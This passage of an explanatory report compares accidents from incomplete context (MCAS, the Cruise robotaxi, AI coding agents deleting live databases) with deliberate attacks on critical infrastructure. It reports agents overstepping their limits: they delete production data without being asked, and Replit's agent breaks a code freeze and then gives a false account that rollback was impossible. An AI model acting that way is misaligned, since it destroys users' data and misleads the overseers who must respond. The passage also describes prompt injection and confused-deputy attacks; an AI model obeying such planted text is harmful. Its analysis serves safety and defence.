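On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one for the whole flight. After the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS responded to the false reading and pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The pilots corrected this with switches on their control wheels. But MCAS was designed to act again five seconds after a correction if the reading was still high. It did so more than 20 times in the last six minutes, and the pilots did not fully counter the last few commands. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

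In March 2019, the reading from the left angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 rose to 74.5 degrees, while the right sensor read 15.3 degrees. The flight data suggest that the pilots cut off electric power to the stabiliser. By then the stabiliser was so far out of position that they had to keep pulling on the control column to hold the aircraft level. The data also suggest that the power was back on shortly before the crash, when MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

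The reading from the other sensor was available, but MCAS didn't use it. Comparing the two would have shown that at least one was wrong, though not which. The pilots' repeated corrections were another sign of trouble, but MCAS responded to each only by pausing.

People also lacked information that others had. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had encountered the same fault, cut off power to the stabiliser and landed safely. The maintenance log did not mention the continuous stall warning or the checklist the crew had used to stop the stabiliser. Indonesian investigators listed this omission among nine contributing factors, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*.

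Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted MCAS command. In its simulator tests, it moved the stabiliser without simulating a faulty sensor, so the test pilots didn't have to deal with the stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings that a faulty sensor also causes. The NTSB found that the pilots on both accident flights, and on the earlier Lion Air flight, did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

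Investigators disagree about how much weight to give the pilots' actions. The Ethiopian final report names the repeated MCAS commands as the probable cause, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB (2023) objected that Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to human performance.

### The Cruise robotaxi accident

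Unlike an aircraft, a car in city traffic can usually stop within seconds and stay where it is. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, but then moved again and dragged her along the road.

Cruise (2024) released an investigation report it had commissioned, which includes a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The table draws on *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), which combines the report's data into a single timeline.

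| Seconds after impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and the software registered a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | The car stopped |
| 1.83 | The car began to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car's video and sound |
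| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation made the software end the manoeuvre |
| 8.8 | The car came to its final stop, about 20 feet (6 metres) from the first |

The car had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute, but it lost track of her after the Nissan hit her. When the car hit her, its body hid most of her from its laser sensors, which could detect only a raised leg. The software calculated that she was beside the car. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal collision, but its response to a side collision was to pull over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but an error in its map led the software to reject the location.

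The car pulled over to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman notes that this term means only a stable stop, and that the risk need not be minimal. In this case, the car had been safer where it first stopped.

One of the Cruise robotaxi's cameras showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs until the final stop. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them. It also had recent data showing a pedestrian close to the car who had then disappeared. The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, and the remote staff connected when it was already pulling over. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed the remote staff's permission before it moved, and that waiting for their confirmation could have prevented the dragging entirely.

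It is less clear whether the first impact was avoidable. She landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent estimated that human drivers take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect, and concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman emphasises that the car could have avoided her if it had braked as soon as she landed. Exponent also found that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

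Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident. The problem was in the design, and Cruise changed it. The *ODI Resume* (2025) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, reports that Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said the car would have stayed where it was with the new version. The company has since ceased operations.

### What these accidents share with AI agents

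Neither system was a language model. MCAS followed a fixed rule. The Cruise car used machine learning to predict how people and vehicles would move, but after a collision it chose from a limited set of prepared responses.

An AI agent could still make the same kind of mistake. Both systems acted on a single interpretation of the situation, and their actions would have made sense if that interpretation had been correct. They then continued despite contrary evidence from their own equipment. The agent that mistakes open hydrants for a burst main makes much the same error. In each case, people had to work out what the software was doing while it was already causing harm.

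All three accidents differ from the pump example in where the decisive information was. The permit existed only on paper. The second sensor and the camera images were on board, and a better design could have used them. The 737 MAX crashes also involved a faulty sensor, whereas every gauge at the waterworks worked.

A language-model agent might notice some conflicts that these systems missed, because it can compare sensor readings, images and written notes without a separate rule for each comparison. But in the experiments on blind goal-directedness, agents sometimes ignored a decisive fact on the screen. An agent's mistakes may also be harder to anticipate. MCAS could move only the stabiliser, and Cruise could correct a specific response to a collision, but an agent with access to many pumps, valves and breakers can combine commands in ways its designers never tested.

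Language-model agents often take several seconds or more to choose a step, which makes them poorly suited to steering a car. Engineers are more likely to use them for occasional decisions, such as isolating part of a water network or resetting a controller. But one such decision can start a process much faster than the agent. If an agent shuts a valve too abruptly, the resulting pressure wave may reach the other end of the main before the agent reads the next measurement.

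## What harm have AI agents done so far by acting on a partial picture?

AI agents built on language models have deleted live databases and interrupted online services. The well-documented cases all come from computing operations. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of such an agent damaging equipment or injuring anyone in a plant, a power grid or a water system.

Most first-hand accounts come from people who lost data or from companies defending their products. They usually establish what the agent did and which permission it used. They are less reliable about what information the agent lacked, because that part is often based on the agent's own explanation. The model writes this explanation afterwards, in answer to a question, and it may not match what actually caused the command.

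### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one that customers rely on. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Claude Opus 4.6, running in the coding program Cursor. During a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, it found login details that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. That volume held the production data. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume.

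To delete the volume, the agent needed a token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for any operation on the account. Railway's system carried out the command without asking for confirmation. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

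Railway then recovered the missing data. Its own account, by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, contradicts Crane's on two points:

- Crane wrote that Railway stored the backups in the same volume, so the deletion destroyed them too. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also keeps copies at another site, and the deletion only made the backups look unavailable.
- Crane wrote that customers couldn't limit what a Railway token allows. Abdelwahab says they can limit one to a single project or environment, but concedes that the set-up process didn't make this obvious.

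They agree that this token allowed far more than its purpose required. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made in its dashboard, and it has since extended this to deletions made by programs.

The rescue also depended on the kind of deletion. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked for the same help after an accidental command erased data inside a database. The reply called the cases very different, because Railway's snapshot had protected PocketOS against the loss of a whole volume.

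Incomplete context only partly explains the harm in the PocketOS case. The missing fact mattered, since deleting a volume that held only test data would have left the rental firms' bookings intact. But the deletion was hard to justify even given what the agent knew. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and its instructions prohibited similar irreversible commands unless the user requested them. It could also have read Railway's documentation before acting.

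Crane concludes from this that written instructions to a model can't be the only safeguard, because the model may not follow them. Abdelwahab puts more weight on context, arguing that a person knows "production" and "staging" mean different things even when the software treats them alike, whereas an agent may not.

### A live database used as scratch space

A case from July 2026 fits the definition better, although the damage was smaller. A developer reworking a personal website connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live database and let it run commands and repair the database's structure without supervision. The developer described the result on Reddit, and Antipov (2026) reconstructs the steps in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, an article on a Russian security news site.

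The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing databases, to compare two versions of the site's database structure. For this comparison, Prisma needs a "shadow" database, which it empties and rebuilds from the project's stored list of past changes. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database as the shadow, and Prisma emptied the live database.

The reset affected all 22 tables and removed almost 130 entries about software tools, 21 comparison set-ups, and the site's users and reviews. Two tables disappeared because the stored list of changes was out of date and did not include them. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild part of the site.

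According to Antipov, the agent mistook the live database for a temporary one. It may instead have correctly identified the database as live but failed to account for Prisma emptying any database used as a shadow database. A clear label on the database would have helped in the first case, and a warning from Prisma in the second. The developer had authorised repairs to the database's structure, and comparing two versions of the structure is a normal step in such repairs. The command would have been reasonable if the address had belonged to a disposable copy.

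The agent noticed the damage within minutes, but the tables were already empty. It stopped and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. Abdelwahab says that agents, in Railway's experience, tend to keep going after a mistake and sometimes make it worse, so this one behaved better than usual.

Models from other developers may have caused similar losses. In *Critical Bug Report*, a user described asking Google's coding program Antigravity, running Gemini 3.1 Pro, for help with administrator access to an app, then finding the app's database empty. According to the agent, it had deleted the tables while trying to reset a password. The user had only a few active clients and expected to restore the information by hand.

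### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, whose platform builds software from plain-language instructions. On the ninth day, the agent deleted a live database. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent said it had erased the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, and the agent's instructions prohibited any further change without explicit permission. Fortune (2025) reports that when Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had panicked after some database queries returned nothing. If it took the empty results to mean that the database was broken or contained nothing of value, it misread a partial picture. But the freeze was in its instructions, and that should have decided the matter. The case is therefore closer to the blind goal-directedness experiments,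 in which agents carried on despite a decisive fact on the screen, than to a case of missing information.

A flaw in Replit's platform gave the agent permission to delete the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and that this should never be possible. The company began to separate development and production databases automatically, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

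Lemkin was missing information too. The agent told him he couldn't restore the database by rolling it back to an earlier version, and he believed it at first, but he later recovered the data himself. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. Lemkin told Fortune that if he had known then what he had learned since, he would have challenged the agent's statements about the damage. In a control room, a wrong answer like this could keep operators from acting while they could still limit an accident.

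### Amazon's Kiro outage and the outdated wiki

The best-known case at a large company is a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, though what the agent lacked is unknown. The Financial Times made the story public, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to their account, summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers allowed Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent, to make changes to a system that customers used. Kiro chose to delete and recreate the system's environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

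Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. The company said the event affected one service, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 geographic regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It also called the newspaper's report of a second outage at AWS entirely false. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as saying that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected".

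Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved and that somebody had too much access, but it calls the tool's involvement a coincidence. It has since made review by a colleague mandatory for access to production systems. The dispute is mainly about whether the tool or the access was the cause. Amazon argues that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same problem. The access made the deletion possible, but it does not explain why deleting a live environment seemed like a good solution. Amazon's statement does not describe what Kiro did or what information it had, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Kiro lacked context, reasoned badly or did what the engineer wanted.

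Amazon has been more specific about an outage on its shopping site in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the Financial Times for four serious incidents at the company in a single week. Amazon said that one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Stale information clearly led to damage in this case, but the tool only made a recommendation, which a person then acted on.

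Amazon also says that AI did not cause this outage, which it attributes to its systems letting one team's error spread too far. However, Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times originally named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone removed the reference before the meeting about those incidents. Amazon maintains that none of the incidents involved code written by AI.

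### The US outages of November 2026

People also made the changes that officials and companies blame for some of the US outages of November 2026. Within about a week, outages hit Microsoft's email service, several large banks, Apple's online services and an internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted flights nationwide. Administration officials denied widespread suspicions of a cyberattack, and none of the affected organisations has reported one.

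AI's suspected role in the US outages was indirect. Banks and agencies now use AI models to search their own software for security flaws, and they hurry to fix those flaws before attackers with similar tools can exploit them. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

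The Washington Sun, citing three unnamed people, reported that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that rushed patches caused the outages. The public explanations vary more, as shown in the table, which draws mainly on ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026).

| Outage | Public explanation | Link to patches for flaws found by AI |
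|---|---|---|
| FAA, all US flights | Work to replace copper wire with fibre-optic cable flooded an older system with data | None in the officials' account |
| JPMorgan Chase | A "software bug" | Senator Mark Warner's office links the banking outages to botched patches |
| Bank of America | Security patching in response to AI | Stated by its chief executive |
| NSA internal network | Maintenance or technical changes, which the Director of National Intelligence gave as the cause of the outages generally | Warner's office makes the same link as for the banks |
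| Apple | An internal update | None stated |

*Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026), from the little-known fact-checking site Crosscheck, rates the Washington Sun's main claim misleading. It also rates the broader idea that patches for AI-found flaws caused the whole wave as unproven, because the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA had given other explanations. That objection is fair for the FAA, where the work was on cables, but weaker for JPMorgan, since a faulty patch is also a software bug.

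Six days later, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said on the record that real-time AI security patching was behind recent banking glitches (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). His statement is stronger evidence than anonymous accounts, but he can speak with authority only about his own bank. ABC News reported the same day that some experts still considered the causes unexplained. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, said that information had come out only in "dribs and drabs".

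None of these accounts describes an AI agent that installed a patch on its own, though some headlines suggest otherwise. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, names AI as the cause, but the article describes organisations that overloaded their own systems with updates.

The people who applied the patches may also have had a partial picture. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that an AI tool can find a flaw in seconds without identifying what else the fix will break, and that whoever approves the patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it affects. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance blamed the number of fixes, which leaves staff too little time to test each one. He expects the problem to ease once organisations have worked through the backlog. Both explanations are plausible, but neither man was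 giving a first-hand account of a particular outage.

### Limits of the incident data

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security products for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in a high number. Even an accurate count would not show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many tasks they completed safely. The failure rate would be almost 2 percent if the 188 cases came from 10,000 comparable tasks, but about 1 in 53,000 if they came from 10 million.

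Publicly known cases are a skewed sample. Crane, Lemkin and the developer with the Prisma problem all chose to post about their losses, but a company that restores its data overnight has little reason to tell anyone. The Kiro outage became known because employees talked to a newspaper. Near misses, such as a deletion that failed because the agent lacked permission, rarely become public.

Incident databases also inherit errors from their sources. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) covers the Prisma case and links to three reports. One of them dates the event to early August, although Antipov had written about it on 30 July. The database also lists later cases with the same causes, harms and AI system as "variants" of the first, so it can have fewer entries than there were events.

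Details of the Kiro story vary between retellings. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, states as fact that Kiro made "unauthorized changes". Amazon disputes that AI was at fault, and even the newspaper's sources said that engineers had allowed Kiro to make the changes. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, places at least two outages in December, whereas The Decoder spreads them over "recent months".

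Some reported incidents may never have happened. One widely copied account, in which an agent misreads a batch job and causes a four-hour outage, appears to have begun as a hypothetical scenario.

### Physical damage

The AI Incident Database contains cases of physical harm, including a 2018 crash in California that killed the driver of a Tesla on Autopilot. But that accident, like the Cruise robotaxi accident, involved driving software, not a language-model agent.

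Computing failures have also disrupted physical operations. The PocketOS deletion left rental firms unable to tell who had booked a car, and a network problem at the FAA, which no AI agent caused, kept aircraft on the ground. Neither account includes any injuries or damaged machinery.

The lack of documented accidents in plants, grids and water systems is weak evidence that agents are safe there. Plant operators may not publish their accidents, and investigators may not record AI as a cause. If a worker accepts an agent's bad recommendation and opens the wrong valve, investigators may attribute the accident to human error, much as Amazon attributed its outages to errors by its own staff.

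Few language-model agents control physical equipment, so there has been little opportunity for accidents. If plants have run agents for a total of *n* years without an accident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* accidents per year, at 95 percent confidence, under a standard statistical rule. Thirty plants that each ran an agent for one year without an accident would still be consistent with one accident per plant every ten years. Simulations, such as those of the sewer pumps in eastern China and Amman's water network, do not count toward *n*.

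## How does this harm compare with deliberate misuse?

Attackers have already caused a kind of physical disruption that nobody has yet documented from a language-model agent. Lee (2026) reports in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that a group known as ELECTRUM attacked Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016. Those attacks predate language-model agents, but they show what someone misusing one in a power grid might try to achieve.

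| | Misuse | Incomplete-context harm |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Depends on how many attackers try and how often they succeed | Grows with the number of actions the system takes |
| Severity | The attacker looks for the worst outcome | The system reaches a bad outcome by chance |
| Target and timing | The attacker chooses both | Wherever and whenever a decisive fact is missing |
| Warning signs | Preparation, such as unusual logins or theft of plant data | Near misses and outdated records |
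| Traces in the logs | Sometimes an unknown login or a deleted entry | Ordinary commands from an authorised system |
| Who can prevent it | Security staff, police, AI developers | Engineers, operators, whoever keeps the plant's records |

Deliberate misuse can cause much more severe harm than a mistake. Suppose a plant has 20 valves, and the worst accident happens only if three particular valves are open together. An attacker who has studied the plant can open exactly those three. A system that opened three valves at random would pick them once in 1,140 tries on average. Real mistakes aren't random, and an agent might open the three together because they appear in the same procedure. But an attacker can also silence the alarms first, which a mistaken agent has no reason to do.

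Attackers usually have to learn how a plant works before they can cause this kind of harm. *Launched*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes a group that surveyed industrial devices in the United States from March to July 2025 to map how their controls fit together. Such preparation gives defenders months to notice an attack. An AI agent that helps run the plant already has access, and no preparation phase precedes its mistakes, so the best warning may be that an operator keeps having to correct the same recommendation.

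An attacker can wait for the coldest night of the year, when a power cut does the most harm. An agent doesn't choose when to make a mistake, but it is more likely to lack a decisive fact during a storm, a fire or a major repair, when a plant also has the least slack. For example, the agent that mistook open hydrants for a burst main cut off the water while firefighters were using it.

Different people can prevent the two harms. The threat of prison may deter an attacker, and AI developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests. Neither would have helped in the pump example, because starting the standby pump was a normal request. The maintenance crew could have prevented that accident by recording its permit where the agent could read it.

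### An invented calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that AI agents at 1,000 sites each take 50,000 automated actions a year, or about one every ten minutes, and that one action in a million causes damage. That makes 50 million actions and 50 damaging mistakes a year. Suppose also that attackers try to misuse these agents five times a year and succeed one time in ten, which makes 0.5 successful attacks a year.

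Misuse then does more harm in total only if an average successful attack is over 100 times worse than an average mistake. If the average mistake wrecks a pump worth €20,000, the average successful attack would have to cause more than €2 million in damage. Poisoning a town's water would easily do more damage than that, but a short interruption at one plant might not.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

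| Change to the example | Damaging mistakes a year | Successful attacks a year | How many times worse an attack must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Only 10 sites use agents, and attackers try as often as before | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| One action in 100 million is dangerous | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Separate safety equipment stops 98 percent of mistakes but no attacks | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Attackers try 100 times a year | 50 | 10 | 5 |

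Nobody knows the real error rate of agents in plants. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one action in a million is dangerous, engineers would need to observe about 3 million actions without a dangerous one. Observing that many would take 60 years at a single site. It would take about three weeks across all 1,000 sites, but only if they shared their data and noticed every dangerous action.

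### One model at many sites

The calculation also assumes that each site makes mistakes independently. If so, three or more of the 50 mistakes would fall on the same day only about once in seven years, so a waterworks with a wrecked pump could normally borrow a crew or spare part from its neighbours.

Sites that run the same model can all fail together. Suppose that instead of the 50 scattered mistakes a year, a faulty update once every 20 years makes the agents at all 1,000 sites err on the same day. The average is still 50 mistakes a year, but 19 years out of 20 pass without an accident, which could look like evidence of safety.

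Simultaneous failures can do far more harm than the same number spread out. A power grid keeps enough in reserve to cover the loss of one large plant, but not of fifty. If the harm grew with the square of the number of sites that fail together, one day with 1,000 failures would do as much harm as a million separate failures. One such day every 20 years would then be as bad as 50,000 separate mistakes a year. An attack on one site would have to be 100,000 times worse than a single mistake for misuse to do more harm.

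However, a shared model also helps attackers. If an attack that works at one site works at all 1,000, one successful attack every two years affects 500 sites a year on average, ten times as many as the mistakes do. Buying models from several developers reduces both risks but doesn't remove them. In the software experiments by Kaddour and colleagues, models from three developers often made the same wrong prediction.

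### What outage statistics show

Telecom operators in the EU must report significant outages, and national authorities pass summaries to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) sorts 188 incidents by cause and measures their impact in user hours, the number of affected users multiplied by the length of the outage. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's figures.

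| Cause | Incidents in 2024 | Share | User hours lost (millions) | Per incident (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | 113 | 60% | 548 | 4.8 |
| Human errors | 35 | 19% | 402 | 11.5 |
| Natural phenomena | 25 | 13% | 605 | 24.2 |
| Malicious actions | 15 | 8% | 184 | 12.3 |

On average, a malicious incident caused only slightly more loss than a human error. In 2023 it caused about 2.4 times as much, which is still far less than 100 times. But most of the malicious incidents in 2024 involved arson, cable cutting or cable theft, so they are weak evidence of what a skilled intruder could do with a control system.

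Faulty software changes and updates most closely resemble an error by a shared model, because one change can reach many users at once. They contributed to 29 of the incidents in 2024 and caused 524 million lost user hours, more than any other technical cause. In 2023 they caused 2,731 million lost user hours, about 70 percent of that year's total.

Statistics for other sectors are harder to interpret. ENISA's figures for energy, drinking water, health, banking and other services show 753 system failures and 466 malicious actions in 2024, but 447 system failures and 941 malicious actions in 2025. CERT.at, Austria's computer emergency response team, suspects in *Incident Reporting* (2026) that new EU reporting rules explain at least part of the reversal. In Austria's data, malicious incidents make up a much higher share of voluntary reports than of mandatory ones. CERT.at considers the EU figures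 unfit for decision-making.

Counting incidents can also exaggerate the harm that attackers do. In the same ENISA data, malicious actions accounted for about 22 million lost user hours in 2025, and system failures for about 187 million. Many attacks interrupt nothing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates EU-Wide Intrusions, says ENISA* reports that only 2 percent of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic, led to a disruption.

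These base rates may not carry over to AI. None of the statistics has a category for AI, so an agent's mistake could count as a system failure or as a human error. The human error figures are based on people, who work more slowly than agents and don't all make the same mistake on the same day. User hours also measure lost service, not injuries or wrecked machinery. Few of the reports come from the plants where such harm is most likely; drinking water accounts for 29 of the 1,954 reports for 2025.

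### The Oldsmar water plant

An investigation may not establish whether an incident was an attack or a mistake. On 5 February 2021, an employee at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setting for sodium hydroxide (lye) rise from 100 to 11,000 parts per million. The plant uses lye to control acidity, but it is poisonous at high doses. The employee quickly restored the old setting. No account of the case mentions an AI system.

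The county sheriff announced the following Monday that an intruder had changed the setting remotely. According to CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?*, the employee had noticed a remote login on the morning of the incident but ignored it because colleagues often connected that way. Two years later, the former city manager, Al Braithwaite, said that the employee who caught the change had probably made it. Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023) quotes him as calling the incident a "non-event" that was over in two minutes.

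Braithwaite said that the FBI had concluded there was no attack, but the FBI itself said only that the investigation "was not able to confirm" that a targeted intrusion had started the incident. ABC Action News' headline, *FBI and former city manager say Oldsmar cyberattack never happened*, therefore goes further than the FBI did. The sheriff's office told both outlets that its case was still open.

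WaterISAC, a group through which US water utilities share security information, had suggested early on that the change might have been a typing error. An operator raising the setting from 100 to 110 could have typed the new number without deleting the two old zeros, which gives 11,000. Whether the change was deliberate or accidental, the control system received a valid command to raise the dose.

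The label influenced policy. Jen Easterly, then director of CISA, cited Oldsmar at a budget hearing to support a $1 billion grant programme for cybersecurity. If officials had regarded the incident as a typing error, they might have asked why the system accepted a value of 11,000.

An AI agent in the plant would have added another possible cause. Dragos' *2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* (2026) warns that without monitoring in place beforehand, a company can't tell whether an attack, an equipment failure, an AI error or an authorised change caused an incident. Some intruders copy configuration files in a way that looks like ordinary troubleshooting. About 30 percent of the cases that Dragos investigated in 2025 began with an operational problem that the plant's owner couldn't explain. Dragos sells monitoring and sees mainly companies that asked for help, so the share may be lower elsewhere.

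To explain an agent's mistake, investigators need a record of its commands and the information it had when it acted, so that they can rerun the case with the missing fact added. Even then, they can't tell from a false maintenance entry whether a saboteur or a tired colleague wrote it.

### Which danger is greater now?

The analyst firm Gartner (2026) predicted in February that "misconfigured AI" would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Its analyst Wam Voster argues that the next major failure may come from a well-intentioned engineer, a flawed update script or a misplaced decimal. In Gartner's example, a model that helps balance a power grid misclassifies ordinary demand as instability and disconnects whole regions.

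This is an opinion from a company that sells advice on such risks. The announcement gives no probability or method, and it doesn't define a shutdown, so an hour-long blackout in one city might or might not count. Misconfiguration also differs from incomplete context. A misplaced decimal is a configuration error, while the model in the grid example may lack the fact that explains the demand.

Other evidence suggests that attackers remain the larger danger. Lee warns that they already operate inside industrial systems whose owners aren't watching for them, and that adopting AI will make this blind spot worse. He calls ELECTRUM's December 2025 attack on Polish energy systems the first major coordinated cyberattack on distributed energy resources, such as wind and solar farms. Dragos counted 119 ransomware groups that affected 3,300 industrial organisations in 2025. These groups typically lock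 a company's computers and demand payment. Every ransomware case in industrial systems that Dragos responded to involved significant disruption.

Deliberate attacks don't always achieve much. Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger, in *Cyber Activity Balance 2025*, count 11 operations at the highest levels of intensity in 2025, down from 18 the year before, and write that defenders thwarted a severe attack on Poland's grid before it had systemic effects. Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) describes an attack on a substation near Cologne that disconnected 4,200 megawatts of generating capacity without destabilizing the wider supply. The article argues that saboteurs with simple means still do more physical damage than AI agents.

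AI may also make attackers more capable. In an isolated laboratory, AI agents navigated unfamiliar industrial systems and moved equipment within minutes (Townsend, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, 2026). ProcessOnline's *Adversaries leveraging public AI tools to target OT systems* (2026) reports that an intruder in Mexico used commercial AI models to identify and target industrial systems.

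The record so far suggests that attackers are the greater danger to physical plants. Attackers have caused blackouts, whereas language-model agents are allowed to act at too few plants for their mistakes to add up, as in the 10-site row of the invented calculation. In computing operations, where agents have wide access, they have already deleted live databases without any attacker. Gartner's forecast would become more plausible if plants gave agents similar access.

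### When an attacker supplies the context

An attacker can also exploit an agent's lack of context, for example by planting false information in a maintenance record or an email that the agent will read. Attackers can hide commands in documents as well, which is called prompt injection. An agent may follow these commands because language models take in facts and instructions as the same kind of text.

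An attacker can also borrow the agent's permissions. A "confused deputy" is a program that has more authority than the person making a request and uses it on their behalf without detecting that it shouldn't. ASD's ACSC, the Australian cyber security centre, and its partner agencies describe an agent that handles a company's purchasing and has broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and through it gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the trusted agent carried out every action.

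Suppose a contractor at the waterworks is allowed to file maintenance reports but not to operate pumps. The contractor knows that the standby pump is still open for repair but reports that the repair is finished. When the pressure next falls, the agent starts the pump. This is misuse, because the contractor intended the damage. If the contractor had instead confused two pumps and filed the same report in good faith, the agent would have sent the same command, but the result would have been incomplete-context harm.

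### Defences against one harm or both

A defence that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions can work in both versions of the contractor's report. An example is a sensor that blocks the pump from starting while its cover is off. Other defences work against only one of the harms:

| Defence | Against an attacker | Against an honest mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what the agent may do | Yes | Yes |
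| A separate safety check on the process | Yes, if the attacker can't disable it | Yes |
| Isolation between sites | Yes | Yes, it can keep an error from spreading |
| Restoring an earlier state | Yes, for data and settings | Yes, for data and settings |
| Authentication, which checks who sent a command | Yes, against impostors | No |
| Encryption of commands | Yes, against eavesdropping and tampering | No |
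| Filters for malicious instructions | Partly | No |
| Complete and current maintenance records | Little, if the attacker can falsify them | Yes |

Authentication does not prevent an honest mistake, because the agent is the system it claims to be. In the pump example, a perfect identity check would have confirmed that the start command came from the authorised agent, and the pump would still have started. Authentication is also of little use against a confused deputy, since the command again comes from the right agent. It helps only if the system checks whether the person behind the request had the authority to make it.

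According to PBS's *Hack exposes vulnerability of cash-strapped U.S. water plants*, the sheriff said that Oldsmar's water goes to holding tanks before it reaches customers, and that a second chemical check would have caught the excess lye. The check would have worked equally well whether the cause was an intruder, a typing error or an AI agent. But an intruder might also try to disable the check, so it is safest if nobody can reach it from the same network.

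Some defences against deliberate misuse increase the risk of harm from incomplete context, and the reverse is also true. Cutting an agent off from email and outside documents removes routes for false information, but it may also block a message that a crew is working on a pump. Connecting the agent to more sources gives it more context, but ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that every added data source gives attackers another way in. Rushed defences can also cause accidental harm, as when Bank of America's urgent security patches disrupted its own services in November 2026.

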